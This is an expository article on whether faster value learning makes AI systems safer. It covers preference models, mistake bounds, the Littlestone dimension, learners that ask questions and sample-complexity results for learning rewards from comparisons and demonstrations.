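# Learning speed as a safety property in value alignment

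## The argument and the terms it uses

Value alignment is the part of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems act in ways that people want or approve of. Nobody has managed to write down completely what people want, so many researchers have the system infer it from what people do, choose, correct or say, which is called value learning. A system that learns this way may have to act before it has finished learning. Until then it works from a poor estimate of what people value, so people will object to some of its actions.

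One proposed way to reduce the harm a system does while learning a person's values is to have it learn them from less feedback. Learning speed then becomes a safety property as well as a matter of efficiency. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, give the example of a robot assistant that learns one person's values from that person's feedback. When the robot steals some candy, the person considers this slightly harmful and gives it a penalty. From that one penalty, the robot should learn to leave candy alone and infer that similar acts are wrong, without trying each of them first. Wynn and colleagues add that a person may be unwilling or unable to give hundreds or thousands of rounds of feedback.

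The argument has four steps:

1. The system acts while it is still learning what people value.
2. While its estimate of those values is poor, each action risks harm.
3. Feedback improves the estimate, and the risk per action falls.
4. So a system that needs fewer rounds of feedback takes fewer harmful actions in all.

Under the right conditions, the argument follows almost by arithmetic. Whether it holds for a particular system depends on those conditions, most of which are missing from the four steps.

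### Where the idea comes from

The argument grew out of a problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such a system has to explore, which means sometimes taking an action that looks second-best to find out what it does. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed safe exploration among five practical research problems. Their running example is an office cleaning robot, which should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They thought that a little prior knowledge would often be enough to avoid the dangerous experiments. For example, a person who wants to learn about tigers needs to know almost nothing about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

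Their remedies included human demonstrations, practice in simulation, staying in situations the system can recover from, and checking risky actions with a person, but not faster learning. In their scheme, safe exploration concerns a system that has the correct objective but knows too little about its surroundings, such as a cleaning robot that does not know what water does to an outlet. The candy robot's ignorance is different, because it may know exactly what happens when it takes the candy and still not know that the person minds.

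Later work focused more on the learning period. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, framed the problem as building agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) included a standard way to compare algorithms by how well they avoid serious mistakes while learning. Most training then took place in simulation, where mistakes do little harm. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei expected this to change because some things, such as human interaction with AI, are hard to simulate. Wynn and colleagues applied the concern to learning values. They treat safe exploration as taking fewer harmful actions and fast learning as needing less feedback, and they measure safe exploration by counting bad actions in simulations.

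### What the learner learns from

A *reward function* assigns each outcome or action a number for how good it is by a person's standards. A value learner tries to recover this function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that many kinds of human feedback fit a single pattern, in which the person chooses from a set of options and is more likely to choose those with higher reward.

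A *demonstration* is an example of the wanted behaviour, shown by a person, and the options are whatever the person could have shown instead. In a *preference comparison*, a person says which of two options is better. An *instruction* states in ordinary language what the person wants, forbids or thinks important, and the learner has to work out which behaviours would satisfy it. A *query* is a question that the learner asks a person instead of acting on a guess.

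Comparisons and demonstrations differ in how much they reveal about a person's reward function. Jeon and colleagues use a small grid world in which a robot walks to a goal past a rug. If a person compares two paths that both reach the goal and prefers the one that avoids the rug, that answer rules out every reward function under which walking on the rug is good, but it gives no information about the goal. A demonstration of the same path rules out more, because the person could have shown a path that never reached the goal but didn't.

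For preference comparisons the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two options, then

P(person prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If two options have equal rewards, the probability that a person picks A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. The formula therefore predicts inconsistent answers when the rewards are close. Developers of language models fit reward numbers to large collections of such answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the formula a useful approximation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that using it doesn't require believing that human values really are single numbers.

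The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward does not change its result. This matters for safety because when a person picks the lesser of two harms, the learner can tell from the answer which is less bad, but not that both were unacceptable.

A *prior* is the weight a learner gives to each candidate reward function before it sees any feedback. When feedback arrives, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the weights. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of that feedback if the candidate were true, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. In the candy case, suppose the robot considers two candidates, one that penalizes only taking candy and one that penalizes taking anything that belongs to someone else. The penalty for taking candy is equally likely under both, so it leaves their relative weights unchanged.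 Any generalization from candy to wallets therefore has to come from the prior.

A prior includes a sense of which acts resemble each other, and Wynn and colleagues study this sense. They use *representational alignment* to mean the degree to which a system and a person judge the same things to be similar. A *linguistic prior* comes from an instruction or from a model trained on text. A *misspecified prior* gives the true reward function little or no weight.

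### How to count the errors

A *mistake* is an action worse than the best available one by more than a stated tolerance, judged by the person's true values. *Regret* is the total value lost while learning, compared with acting on the true values from the start. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) defines both measures by the gap in each round between the best achievable value and the value the learner obtained. Mistakes are counted as the rounds in which the gap exceeds the tolerance, and regret is the sum of the gaps. With a tolerance of 5, four rounds with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 50 produce one mistake and a regret of 53.

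A *mistake bound* is a proven upper limit on the total number of mistakes a learner makes, however long it runs. *Sample complexity* is the number of examples or answers a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability, such as the number of comparisons it needs to have a 95% chance of predicting a person's choices with 90% accuracy. The *error-prone period* is the series of actions a learner takes before its error rate falls below a stated level.

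### A worked example

The argument is strongest when an assistant's error rate keeps halving. If it errs in 20% of its actions at first and the rate halves every 100 actions, it can be expected to make about 29 mistakes in total, no matter how long it runs. If the rate halves every 10 actions, the total is about 3.

Now suppose that the fast learner has picked up something slightly wrong and settles at a lasting error rate of 1%.

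| Learner | Mistakes in 100 actions | In 1,000 | In 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 100 actions | 14 | 29 | 29 |
| Halves every 10 actions | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Halves every 10 actions, then stays at 1% | 3 | 12 | about 100 |

Over 10,000 actions, the flawed fast learner does more than three times as badly as the slow one. But the slow learner pulls ahead only after roughly 2,650 actions, so a trial of a few hundred actions would rank the two in the wrong order.

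If a learner's error rate does go to zero, its total number of mistakes is roughly 1.44 times its starting error rate times the number of actions it takes to halve the rate. The starting rate therefore matters as much as the speed. At the same slow pace, an assistant that starts with a 10% error rate makes about half as many mistakes as one that starts at 20%. A better prior is one way to lower the starting rate.

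The example also assumes generous feedback, with one comment per action. If the person comments on only one action in ten, a learner that halves its error rate with every ten comments needs 100 actions per halving, and its total rises back to 29 mistakes.

Clock time is separate from the amount of feedback a learner needs. An assistant that performs 1,000 actions an hour and receives its first correction at the end of the hour has already made about 200 mistakes, no matter how much it learns from that correction. Faster hardware can shorten training without reducing the feedback needed, and it can increase mistakes if the assistant takes more actions between corrections. Amodei and colleagues wanted learners to need both fewer feedback requests and less total training time. The safety argument is about feedback, and needing less of it reduces mistakes only if the assistant does not act faster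 than a person can correct it.

### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that the system acts on people while it learns. Many language models have mostly not done this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes an early recipe in which developers trained a language model on about 10,000 example answers, then trained a reward model on comparisons for about 100,000 prompts, then trained the language model against that reward model on roughly 100,000 more prompts. Users got the model after this training, so a bad answer during training reached a rater or a scoring program, and the harm to users depended on the error rate that remained at the end. For such a system, fast learning mainly saves money on raters.

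The argument applies more strongly to systems that keep learning while in use. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) built such an agent, which runs errands for simulated users and keeps written notes on their preferences. They measured its cumulative error, the running count of actions that differ from the best one under the user's true preferences. A version that learned only from corrections made large errors early on. Versions that could ask the user first largely avoided them, so learning faster from mistakes is only one way to shorten the error-prone period.

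Errors also have to fall as feedback comes in, and stay low. Liang and colleagues tested this by changing the users' preferences partway through. One version of their agent could ask questions but received no corrections. By the time of the change, its notes left it confident, so it asked nothing and kept following the old preferences. Its success rate on household tasks fell from 54.1% before the change to 35.7% after it, below the 44.8% achieved by an agent with no memory. Language models played the users, so the exact figures may not carry over to people. But the problem looks general, because a learner that asks only when it is unsure cannot discover that a preference it is confident about has changed. The total number of errors also isn't fixed if people keep changing their minds. In Liang and colleagues' analysis, a learner that corrects itself after its first error following each change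 still makes about one mistake per change, on rounds where it has no reason to ask.

The argument also assumes that mistakes are roughly equally harmful. Three mistakes are better than 29 only if none of the three is a disaster. Regret accounts for the size of mistakes, but Dann and colleagues point out that it cannot distinguish a few severe mistakes from many small ones. In drug treatment, rare grave complications and frequent mild side effects can add up to the same regret, but most patients would not consider them the same. Some harm is also irreversible, so nothing the system learns afterwards can make up for it.

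The last assumption, that the learner converges on the right values, fails in the third row of the table and is probably the hardest to check. A learner may stop learning too early. Dann and colleagues note that many algorithms with a proven limit on mistakes stop learning once they are within the tolerance, so they can make a small error in every round forever. None of these errors counts as a mistake, but the total regret from them has no upper limit.

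A learner may also misread its teacher. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the system has to guess which options a person was choosing from, it may guess wrongly and draw worse conclusions about the reward. Suppose someone carries boxes across the rug because the other door is locked. A robot that believes the other door was open will infer that the person likes walking on the rug. It becomes more certain of this mistake with each box, and a faster learner becomes certain after fewer boxes.

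## Proofs about the number of mistakes before a learner stops erring

For some learners, a mistake bound can be proved in advance. The simplest case is a learner that starts with a finite list of candidate reward functions, one of which is the person's true one. Suppose each candidate sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable, and the learner has to guess whether each action that comes up is acceptable.

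*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gives a short proof that limits the number of mistakes made by a learner using the *halving algorithm*. The learner keeps a list of candidate reward functions and guesses what the majority of them predict. When the person corrects a wrong guess, the learner crosses off every candidate that agreed with it. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the list, but never the true reward function. A list of 1,024 candidates can be halved only ten times before one is left, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, however long it runs. With N candidates, it makes at most log2 N mistakes.

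Lengthening the list therefore adds few mistakes, and even a million candidates allow at most 19. The proof also works if the learner changes its list only after a mistake, so with 1,024 candidates it needs at most ten corrections and no other feedback.

The mistake bound holds for any order of situations, including the worst one, so, as Littlestone points out, nobody can say how early the mistakes will come. A household robot could work for a year in one kitchen without a mistake and then make all ten in its first week in another house. The bound doesn't limit how long the learner remains prone to error, and a long record without mistakes doesn't show that it has finished learning.

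### The Littlestone dimension

The upper bound of log2 N mistakes is often higher than necessary. Suppose a house contains 1,024 objects and there is exactly one that the person doesn't want the robot to move. The learner starts with 1,024 candidates, one for each object. The halving learner guesses that each object is fine to move, because almost all of its candidates agree on that. If it moves the wrong object, it learns which one the person cares about, so it makes at most one mistake, while the bound allows 10.

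The worst case for the learner is an adversary that picks each situation, waits for the learner's guess and declares it wrong. The adversary's answers must stay consistent with at least one candidate, which limits how long it can continue. A *mistake tree* maps its options. Each branching point is a situation, the two branches are the two possible answers, and every path to the bottom must match some candidate. If the tree is complete, meaning every path has the same length k, the adversary can force k mistakes. The *Littlestone dimension* of a set of candidates is the depth of its deepest complete mistake tree.

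Littlestone proved that this depth is the best possible mistake bound for learners that don't randomize. The learner that achieves it resembles the halving learner, but it predicts with the group of candidates that has the deeper tree instead of the larger group. Each mistake therefore leaves it with candidates that have a shallower tree than before. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) gives a matching measure for learners that randomize.

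Because the definition doesn't depend on the number of candidates, it also works for infinite sets. If the house held infinitely many objects and the person minded the robot moving only one of them, the dimension would still be 1. Other infinite sets have no mistake bound. Suppose a person's limit for how loud music may be lies somewhere on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. The adversary asks about 0.5 and declares the guess wrong, then asks about 0.25 or 0.75, and can go on like this forever. Mistake trees of any depth therefore exist, and *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) defines the Littlestone dimension as infinite in such cases. Rewards are usually numbers on a continuous scale, so a mistake bound for them needs a tolerance below which errors no longer count.

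### A learner that never guesses

The halving learner finds out what people want by making mistakes. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that may instead say "I don't know" and then receive the right answer. In value learning, saying "I don't know" is a query. The simplest version of this learner keeps the same list of candidates but acts only when all the remaining candidates agree. If the true reward function is on the list, it never makes a mistake. It asks only when candidates disagree, so each answer removes at least one of them, and it asks at most N − 1 questions, or 1,023 for 1,024 candidates.

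In the house with 1,024 objects, the learner can need that many because it asks about one object after another, and each "that's fine" rules out only one candidate.

Li and colleagues also describe a case with a wider gap. Put in terms of values, an action is acceptable only if it meets every condition in some subset of n possible conditions, and the learner doesn't know which subset. A learner that guesses "unacceptable" whenever it is unsure makes at most n + 1 mistakes. A learner that never guesses may need on the order of 2^(n/2) questions, or a million for 40 conditions. The guesser's mistakes are all refusals of actions the person would have allowed. A mistake bound counts these the same as harmful actions, although most people would prefer 41 needless refusals to 41 harmful actions.

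So the learner that needs the least feedback doesn't make the fewest mistakes. The halving learner needs at most ten corrections, but each follows a mistake, while the learner that never guesses makes no mistakes but may need a hundred times as much feedback. The last step of the speed argument infers fewer harmful actions from less feedback. That inference holds for learners that get feedback only by making mistakes, because they receive one correction per mistake, but it fails when a learner can get feedback by asking.

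Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied learners that may both make mistakes and say "I don't know". Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, give an upper bound of (k + 1) · N^(1/(k + 1)) questions for a learner that has N candidates and is allowed k mistakes. The table below lists the upper bounds for 1,024 candidates, with the two pure strategies in the first and last rows.

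| Mistakes allowed | Questions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 |

Allowing the learner one mistake lowers the maximum number of questions by more than 900. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a mistake is compared with a question. If one mistake is as bad as 100 questions, the worst case for the learner allowed one mistake is equivalent to 164 questions, compared with 1,000 for the learner that always guesses and 1,023 for the one that never does. Under these upper bounds, always guessing is best only if a mistake is less bad than about three questions, and never guessing is best only if a mistake is worse than about 960. Some mistakes are that bad, and proofs about asking a mentor under catastrophic risk deal with them separately.

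### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

A list of yes-or-no rules describes a person's values only crudely. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) proved a mistake bound for numerical reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour. Watching someone do one task isn't enough to identify that function, because infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour, so Amin and colleagues have the same person and agent interact across many tasks.

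The reward in each task has two parts. The agent knows the first part, which is specific to the task, such as a self-driving car's reward for parking in the space. The second part is the person's own, such as a reward for not boxing in the neighbouring cars. It is hidden from the agent and stays the same in every task. It consists of d numbers between −1 and 1, one for each feature of the world that the person might care about.

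Tasks arrive in any order. For each one, the agent proposes a way of behaving, and the person compares its value with that of the best behaviour. If the shortfall is no more than a tolerance ε, the person stays silent. A larger shortfall is called a surprise and counts as a mistake, and the person then demonstrates the best behaviour for the task. A surprise does no harm if the person checks the proposal before the agent carries it out, but in a later version of the protocol the agent acts before the person can check.

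The agent treats each candidate reward function as a point in d-dimensional space and uses an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) to track the points it has not ruled out.

1. The agent starts with the smallest ellipsoid that contains every candidate.
2. In each task it takes the centre of the ellipsoid as its estimate and does what would be best if that estimate were true.
3. If the person is silent, it changes nothing.
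4. If the person demonstrates something better, the agent cuts the ellipsoid in half through its centre and discards the half that the demonstration contradicts.
5. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half and continues from the new centre.

Suppose the car squeezes past a cyclist, and the person demonstrates waiting behind instead. The centre gives squeezing past at least as much reward as waiting, while the person rates waiting higher by more than ε. So the person's true reward function gives waiting more reward, relative to squeezing past, than the centre does. The agent can therefore discard every candidate that gives waiting less relative reward than the centre does, without discarding the true one.

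The proof tracks the volume of the ellipsoid. A half-ellipsoid is not an ellipsoid, so the new one in step 5 takes some discarded candidates back in, and the volume falls by much less than half. With d = 10 it falls by at least 4.4% per mistake. But it can't fall forever. Every mistake involves a gap of more than ε, and a candidate that is very close to the truth would get such a gap roughly right. A cut therefore never removes a candidate whose numbers are all within ε/2 of the true ones. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius √d and always keeps at least the volume of a ball of radius ε/4. The number of 4.4% reductions that fit between those two volumes is the mistake bound. In general form:

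mistakes ≤ 2d(d + 1) · ln(4√d/ε)

For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the first factor is 220 and the logarithm is about 4.84, so the ceiling is about 1,065 mistakes. Making the tolerance ten times stricter raises the ceiling only to about 1,570, while doubling the number of features to 20, with ε still at 0.1, raises it to about 4,360. The ceiling therefore depends much more on how many features a person might care about than on how precise the agent has to be.

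A ceiling of 1,065 mistakes is not very reassuring for a system with only ten features. Much of it comes from the wrapping in step 5. If every mistake halved the volume, the ceiling would be about 70.

Amin and colleagues also proved that any learner makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes in the worst case. In their proof, an adversary tests one feature per task. It adjusts the known part of the reward so that the right choice depends on whether the person's hidden number for that feature is above or below the midpoint of the range still possible. The agent then has about an even chance of being wrong, whatever its method. After one round for each of the d features, every range is half as wide and the adversary starts again. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the constants in the proof guarantee only about 5 mistakes on average, far fewer than the ellipsoid method might make.

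Experiments suggest that the proven ceilings on mistakes are a poor guide to which method learns faster in practice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) compared an ellipsoid method with methods that adjust an estimate in small steps. The ellipsoid method had the better theoretical guarantee, but the others needed fewer demonstrations. They could reuse old demonstrations, which their theoretical analysis did not allow.

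### Choosing the tasks, and noisy demonstrations

The agent can learn far faster if it picks the tasks itself. Amin and colleagues give it a world in which the person, starting from any place, can either stay or leave for a reference place with a reward of zero. The agent adds a known bonus or penalty to the hidden reward of each place. The sum of the hidden reward and this adjustment is at least zero if the person stays, and at most zero if the person leaves. One demonstration can cover all the places, so the agent learns this about every place at once. It then changes the adjustments to split each place's remaining range of possible rewards in half, and asks for another demonstration.

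The number of demonstrations is of order log(1/ε) and does not depend on d. Each hidden reward is initially known only to lie between −1 and 1, so four demonstrations are enough to determine every reward to within 0.1, whether there are ten places or ten thousand. The agent also makes no mistakes while learning, because only the person acts. However, the agent must be able to set up any task it likes, and the person must reveal what they would do from every starting point. Few real situations allow this. If the surroundings are fixed and every available action leads to the same result, the person's choices reveal nothing.

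Learning is much slower when demonstrations are noisy. So far a demonstration has meant the person's complete way of behaving, but in practice the person would show a single run, which depends partly on luck. Amin and colleagues therefore collect a batch of mistakes and make one cut from the average. The agent keeps erring while the batch fills up, so the ceiling on mistakes rises to order d²/ε², ignoring logarithms. Making the tolerance ten times stricter now multiplies the ceiling by about a hundred, instead of raising it by half. The person also has to start each run from the exact situation in which the agent went wrong, since a run from the beginning of the task might never reach it.

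Inconsistent answers also increase the number of questions a learner must ask. Suppose a learner must estimate how often a person would approve of something, to within ten percentage points and with 95% confidence. One question would be enough if the person could state the frequency, but if each answer is a yes or no that varies between occasions, the formula in Li and colleagues gives about 185 questions.

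### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused mostly on a similar problem, *online inverse linear optimization*. As before, the learner recommends an action in each round, and the person's values are d fixed, hidden numbers. But the person now shows the best action in every round, even when the recommendation was good, and the proofs bound regret instead of the number of mistakes.

The proven upper bounds on regret have fallen quickly. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) reached a bound of order d log T after T rounds, which grows slowly but without limit. *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (2026) lowered the bound to order d, independent of T. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then proved that an expected regret of order √d is possible for a run of any length, and that no learner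 can improve on that order. Sakaue's method may take impractically long to compute. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026) achieves the same order with a deterministic method that runs in polynomial time.

These results describe how the bounds grow, and the constants can be enormous. Sakaue's proven ceiling on total loss is 2^21 · √d, or about 6.6 million for d = 10. A learner in this setting can lose at most 2 per round, so any learner stays under the ceiling for the first three million rounds. Sakaue didn't try to make the constant small, and a real learner would probably do far better, but the proof can't be used to predict how an assistant will behave in its first month.

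If total regret is at most B, a learner makes fewer than B/ε mistakes that each lose more than ε, but it may keep making smaller ones forever. Kitaoka (2026), in *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, proves a finite limit on mistakes of any size for problems where the options consist of whole-number choices, such as which items to pack, and each situation has a single best option. The proof relies on a margin, which means that under some candidate for the person's values, not necessarily the true one, the person's best option beats every alternative by at least a fixed amount in every situation. Problems of this kind always have such a margin. Kitaoka's learner changes its estimate only after a mistake, as the halving and ellipsoid learners do.

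### What the proofs take for granted

In all of these proofs, the true reward function is among the candidates. Zhang and Chaudhuri studied the case where a person's judgments match one of the candidates except on up to l occasions. They found a finite list of candidates for which any learner that asks a limited number of questions must make at least l mistakes. If someone's wishes follow a simple rule with 30 exceptions, such a learner can be forced to make 30 mistakes, however quickly it learns the rule.

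The person also has to demonstrate what is really best. The ellipsoid learner has no step for undoing a cut, so one careless demonstration can permanently remove the true reward function. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) describes this danger and newer methods that tolerate it. Their upper bounds on regret include an extra term for the errors, whereas the older proofs no longer apply when errors occur.

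Amin and colleagues say that behaviour that is worse than it should be arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person fails to notice. This is convenient for the proof but hard to accept as a standard of safety. An assistant could renew an overpriced insurance policy every year forever without adding to the count, because the person never objects. Judged by the person's true values, the number of such mistakes has no limit. One way around this is for the person to demonstrate the right answer in every round, so that they don't have to catch the learner's errors. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) draws on proofs that a learner can have a mistake bound in this setting, even though it never finds out which of its own answers were wrong.

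Finally, the person's values have to stay the same. A halving learner that has crossed off a candidate can't return to it if the person's values later change to match it. If the learner knew when the change had happened, it could start again with the full list, making up to ten more mistakes for each change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes a related assumption, that the person's behaviour is fixed. In that paper, the person is still learning how to get what they want, so their early choices are a worse guide than their later ones, but what they want doesn't change.

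## Proofs about how much feedback a reward function takes to learn

A mistake bound limits how often a learner errs, but not how many answers it needs. Counting gives the simplest minimum. Nine yes-or-no answers can come out in only 512 ways, so they can't pick out one reward function from a list of 1,024, but ten answers can. In information theory, a yes-or-no answer carries at most one *bit*, and identifying one of 1,024 equally likely candidates takes ten bits.

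The answer to a yes-or-no question gives a full bit of information only if the learner assigned both answers equal probability beforehand. In the house with 1,024 objects, one of which the robot must not move, a question about a particular vase will almost certainly get the reply that moving it is fine. Such an answer gives about 0.011 bits on average, so a learner that asks about one object at a time may need 1,023 questions. If half the objects are upstairs, asking whether the forbidden one is upstairs gives a full bit, and ten questions that each halve the remaining objects are enough.

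Wrong answers raise the minimum. Suppose the person answers correctly only 75% of the time, which under the Bradley–Terry model happens when two rewards differ by about 1.1. Each answer then carries at most

1 + 0.75 · log2 0.75 + 0.25 · log2 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

so a learner needs at least about 53 answers to be nearly certain which of the 1,024 candidates is right. A simple method needs many more. If the learner asks each of its ten questions 23 times and goes with the majority, it uses 230 answers and has about a 95% chance of ending up with the right candidate.

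### Learning a reward from comparisons

Realistic reward functions don't come from a short list, so theorists usually treat the reward as a weighted sum of d features, and the learner has to find the d weights. For a language model, the features are typically the numbers in its last internal layer. Liu, Shi and Sun's 2026 survey, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives d as 768 for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3.

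The standard way to find the weights is *maximum likelihood*: the learner picks the weights under which the answers it received were most probable. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed how accurate this is when people answer according to Bradley–Terry. After n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

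error ≤ C · κ · √((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)

The error is the typical gap (root mean square) between the predicted and true reward differences over the pairs that people compared. C is an unspecified constant, and κ depends on how far apart two rewards can be.

Because C is unspecified, the formula shows how the number of comparisons scales, but not the number itself. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. At 95% confidence, going from 10 features to the 4,096 of a small LLaMA model takes about 315 times as many. Zhu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can make the loss from acting on what was learned shrink faster than √(d/n), so the square root isn't a weakness of maximum likelihood in particular.

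The factor κ grows very quickly with D, the largest possible gap between two rewards. It equals 2 + e^D + e^(−D), which is about 5 for a gap of 1, 22 for a gap of 3 and 150 for a gap of 5. In Zhu and colleagues' bound, the number of comparisons needed grows with κ², so a gap of 3 multiplies it by about 490. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the factor in the error from κ to √κ, which lowers that multiplier to about 22. Their bound has an extra logarithmic factor, but it holds at every stage of learning at once.

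Large gaps in reward are hard to measure because people's answers become nearly unanimous. Suppose one outcome is worse than normal by 5 and another is worse by 10. People prefer the normal outcome 99.3% of the time in the first case and 99.995% in the second. The two sets of answers look identical until somebody chooses the bad outcome, and even for the milder one, it takes about 450 comparisons to have a 95% chance of seeing that choice at least once. A learner can therefore tell quickly that both outcomes are bad, but takes much longer to learn how bad they are. Comparing the two bad outcomes reveals which is worse, but measuring the gap between them efficiently requires comparisons with outcomes in between. This is a drawback for safety because a system that weighs risks must distinguish bad outcomes from disastrous ones.

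The choice of questions matters for the same reason. According to Liu, Shi and Sun, a comparison is most informative when the two options differ a lot in their features and the answer is still uncertain. An answer the learner can predict with 95% confidence gives about a fifth as much information about the size of the reward gap as a 50/50 one.

People can also rank several options at once. Seven options can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so a full ranking carries up to 12.3 bits. Developers often split a ranking into pairs and treat each pair as a separate comparison. Zhu and colleagues proved that this method also converges on the true weights, but that fitting the ranking as a whole is more accurate once there is enough data. In their simulations, the advantage was larger for rankings of nine options than of four.

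All of these bounds depend on *coverage*, meaning how much the compared options differ in each feature. Suppose people compare delivery routes for a robot, and only 1% of the pairs differ in whether the robot crosses a flower bed. The bound on the error for that feature is then about ten times as large as for a feature that differs in every pair, and reducing it to the same size takes a hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind. If no pair differs in whether the robot crosses the flower bed, the learner can't find out how much people care about that feature from any number of answers. Zhu and colleagues point out that a learner that can choose its questions should ask about the pairs whose differences its past data cover worst.

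### Limited attention

Bradley–Terry treats an even split of answers as a sign that two options are about equally good. People also split evenly when they fail to notice an important difference, such as a subtle falsehood in a fluent answer. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds two terms to the model to allow for this:

log-odds of choosing A over B = η + β · (r(A) − r(B))

Here β measures how much attention the person gives to what matters in the comparison, and η is a bias unrelated to quality, such as a habit of picking the first option. If β is zero and there is no bias, the person is equally likely to pick either option, however large the true difference between them.

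When β is small, the information in each answer is proportional to β². Xing derives a minimum number of answers for the simplest task, deciding which of two options is better. If the true gap between the options is 1, β is 1 and the learner may be wrong at most 5% of the time, it needs at least 4 answers. If β is 0.1, it needs at least 325. Making up for careless answers by asking more people the same question therefore takes many more answers than getting people to look carefully. Choosing questions cleverly doesn't help unless it changes how carefully people look. Some experiments with human teachers use explanations to direct their attention.

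Uneven attention can also make the learner converge on the wrong ranking. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time, because the flaw in C is much easier to spot next to B. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, but maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry ranks B first because it treats B's large margin over C as evidence that B is very good. With more answers, the learner becomes more confident in this wrong ranking.

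A more flexible reward model doesn't solve the problem. Xing proved that if attention and bias can vary freely between pairs, any set of reward numbers fits the same choice frequencies. The learner needs another source of information to tell a small difference in reward from a large one that people overlooked.

Real votes show a weak pattern of this kind. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two language models' answers. If each model had a single score and people voted by Bradley–Terry, model A's margin over C would equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, about 4.2% of the variation was inconsistent with this rule, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The difference is statistically significant, but giving each model a single score loses less than 0.004 bits per comparison. Xing notes that pooling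 different voters and prompts could cause the same pattern, so the data don't establish that attention is responsible.

Response times could provide extra information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer and 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, since people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Judging angles is much simpler than judging values, so these figures may not apply to value judgments.

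The same people differed by a factor of six in how strongly their choices followed the true difference. When differences are small, one answer from the most reliable person therefore carries as much information as about 36 from the least reliable. For this reason, some of the methods that Liu, Shi and Sun review select both the question and the person to ask.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations

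A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison, as in the rug example. If a robot takes ten steps with four possible moves at each, there are about a million paths, so showing the best one can convey up to 20 bits.

The proven bounds don't reflect this advantage. Zhu and colleagues gave what they describe as the first sample-complexity bound for *maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, a common method that assumes people choose whole paths with probability proportional to the exponential of the path's reward. The error bound is again proportional to √(d/n), but it is also proportional to the number of possible paths. With a million paths, this extra factor multiplies the number of demonstrations that guarantees a given accuracy by about a trillion.

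This factor probably comes from the proof more than from the problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that treating each demonstration as a set of comparisons, between the chosen path and every other, could improve the bound. The factor also falls to 16 if the learner models each move as a separate choice, based on how good that move is in the long run, because the bound then depends on the four available moves instead of the million paths. So these results show that enough varied demonstrations will identify a linear reward, but they don't show that demonstrations need less feedback than comparisons.

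### Rewards that more data cannot separate

Often no number of demonstrations is enough to identify a reward function. Suppose a robot watches someone turn left at the end of a corridor every morning to get coffee. One candidate reward function assigns reward to being in the kitchen, and another to turning left. The kitchen is on the left in this building, so both predict the same behaviour, and even a thousand mornings of watching won't help the robot tell which is right. If the person moves to a building where the kitchen is on the right, the two reward functions predict opposite turns.

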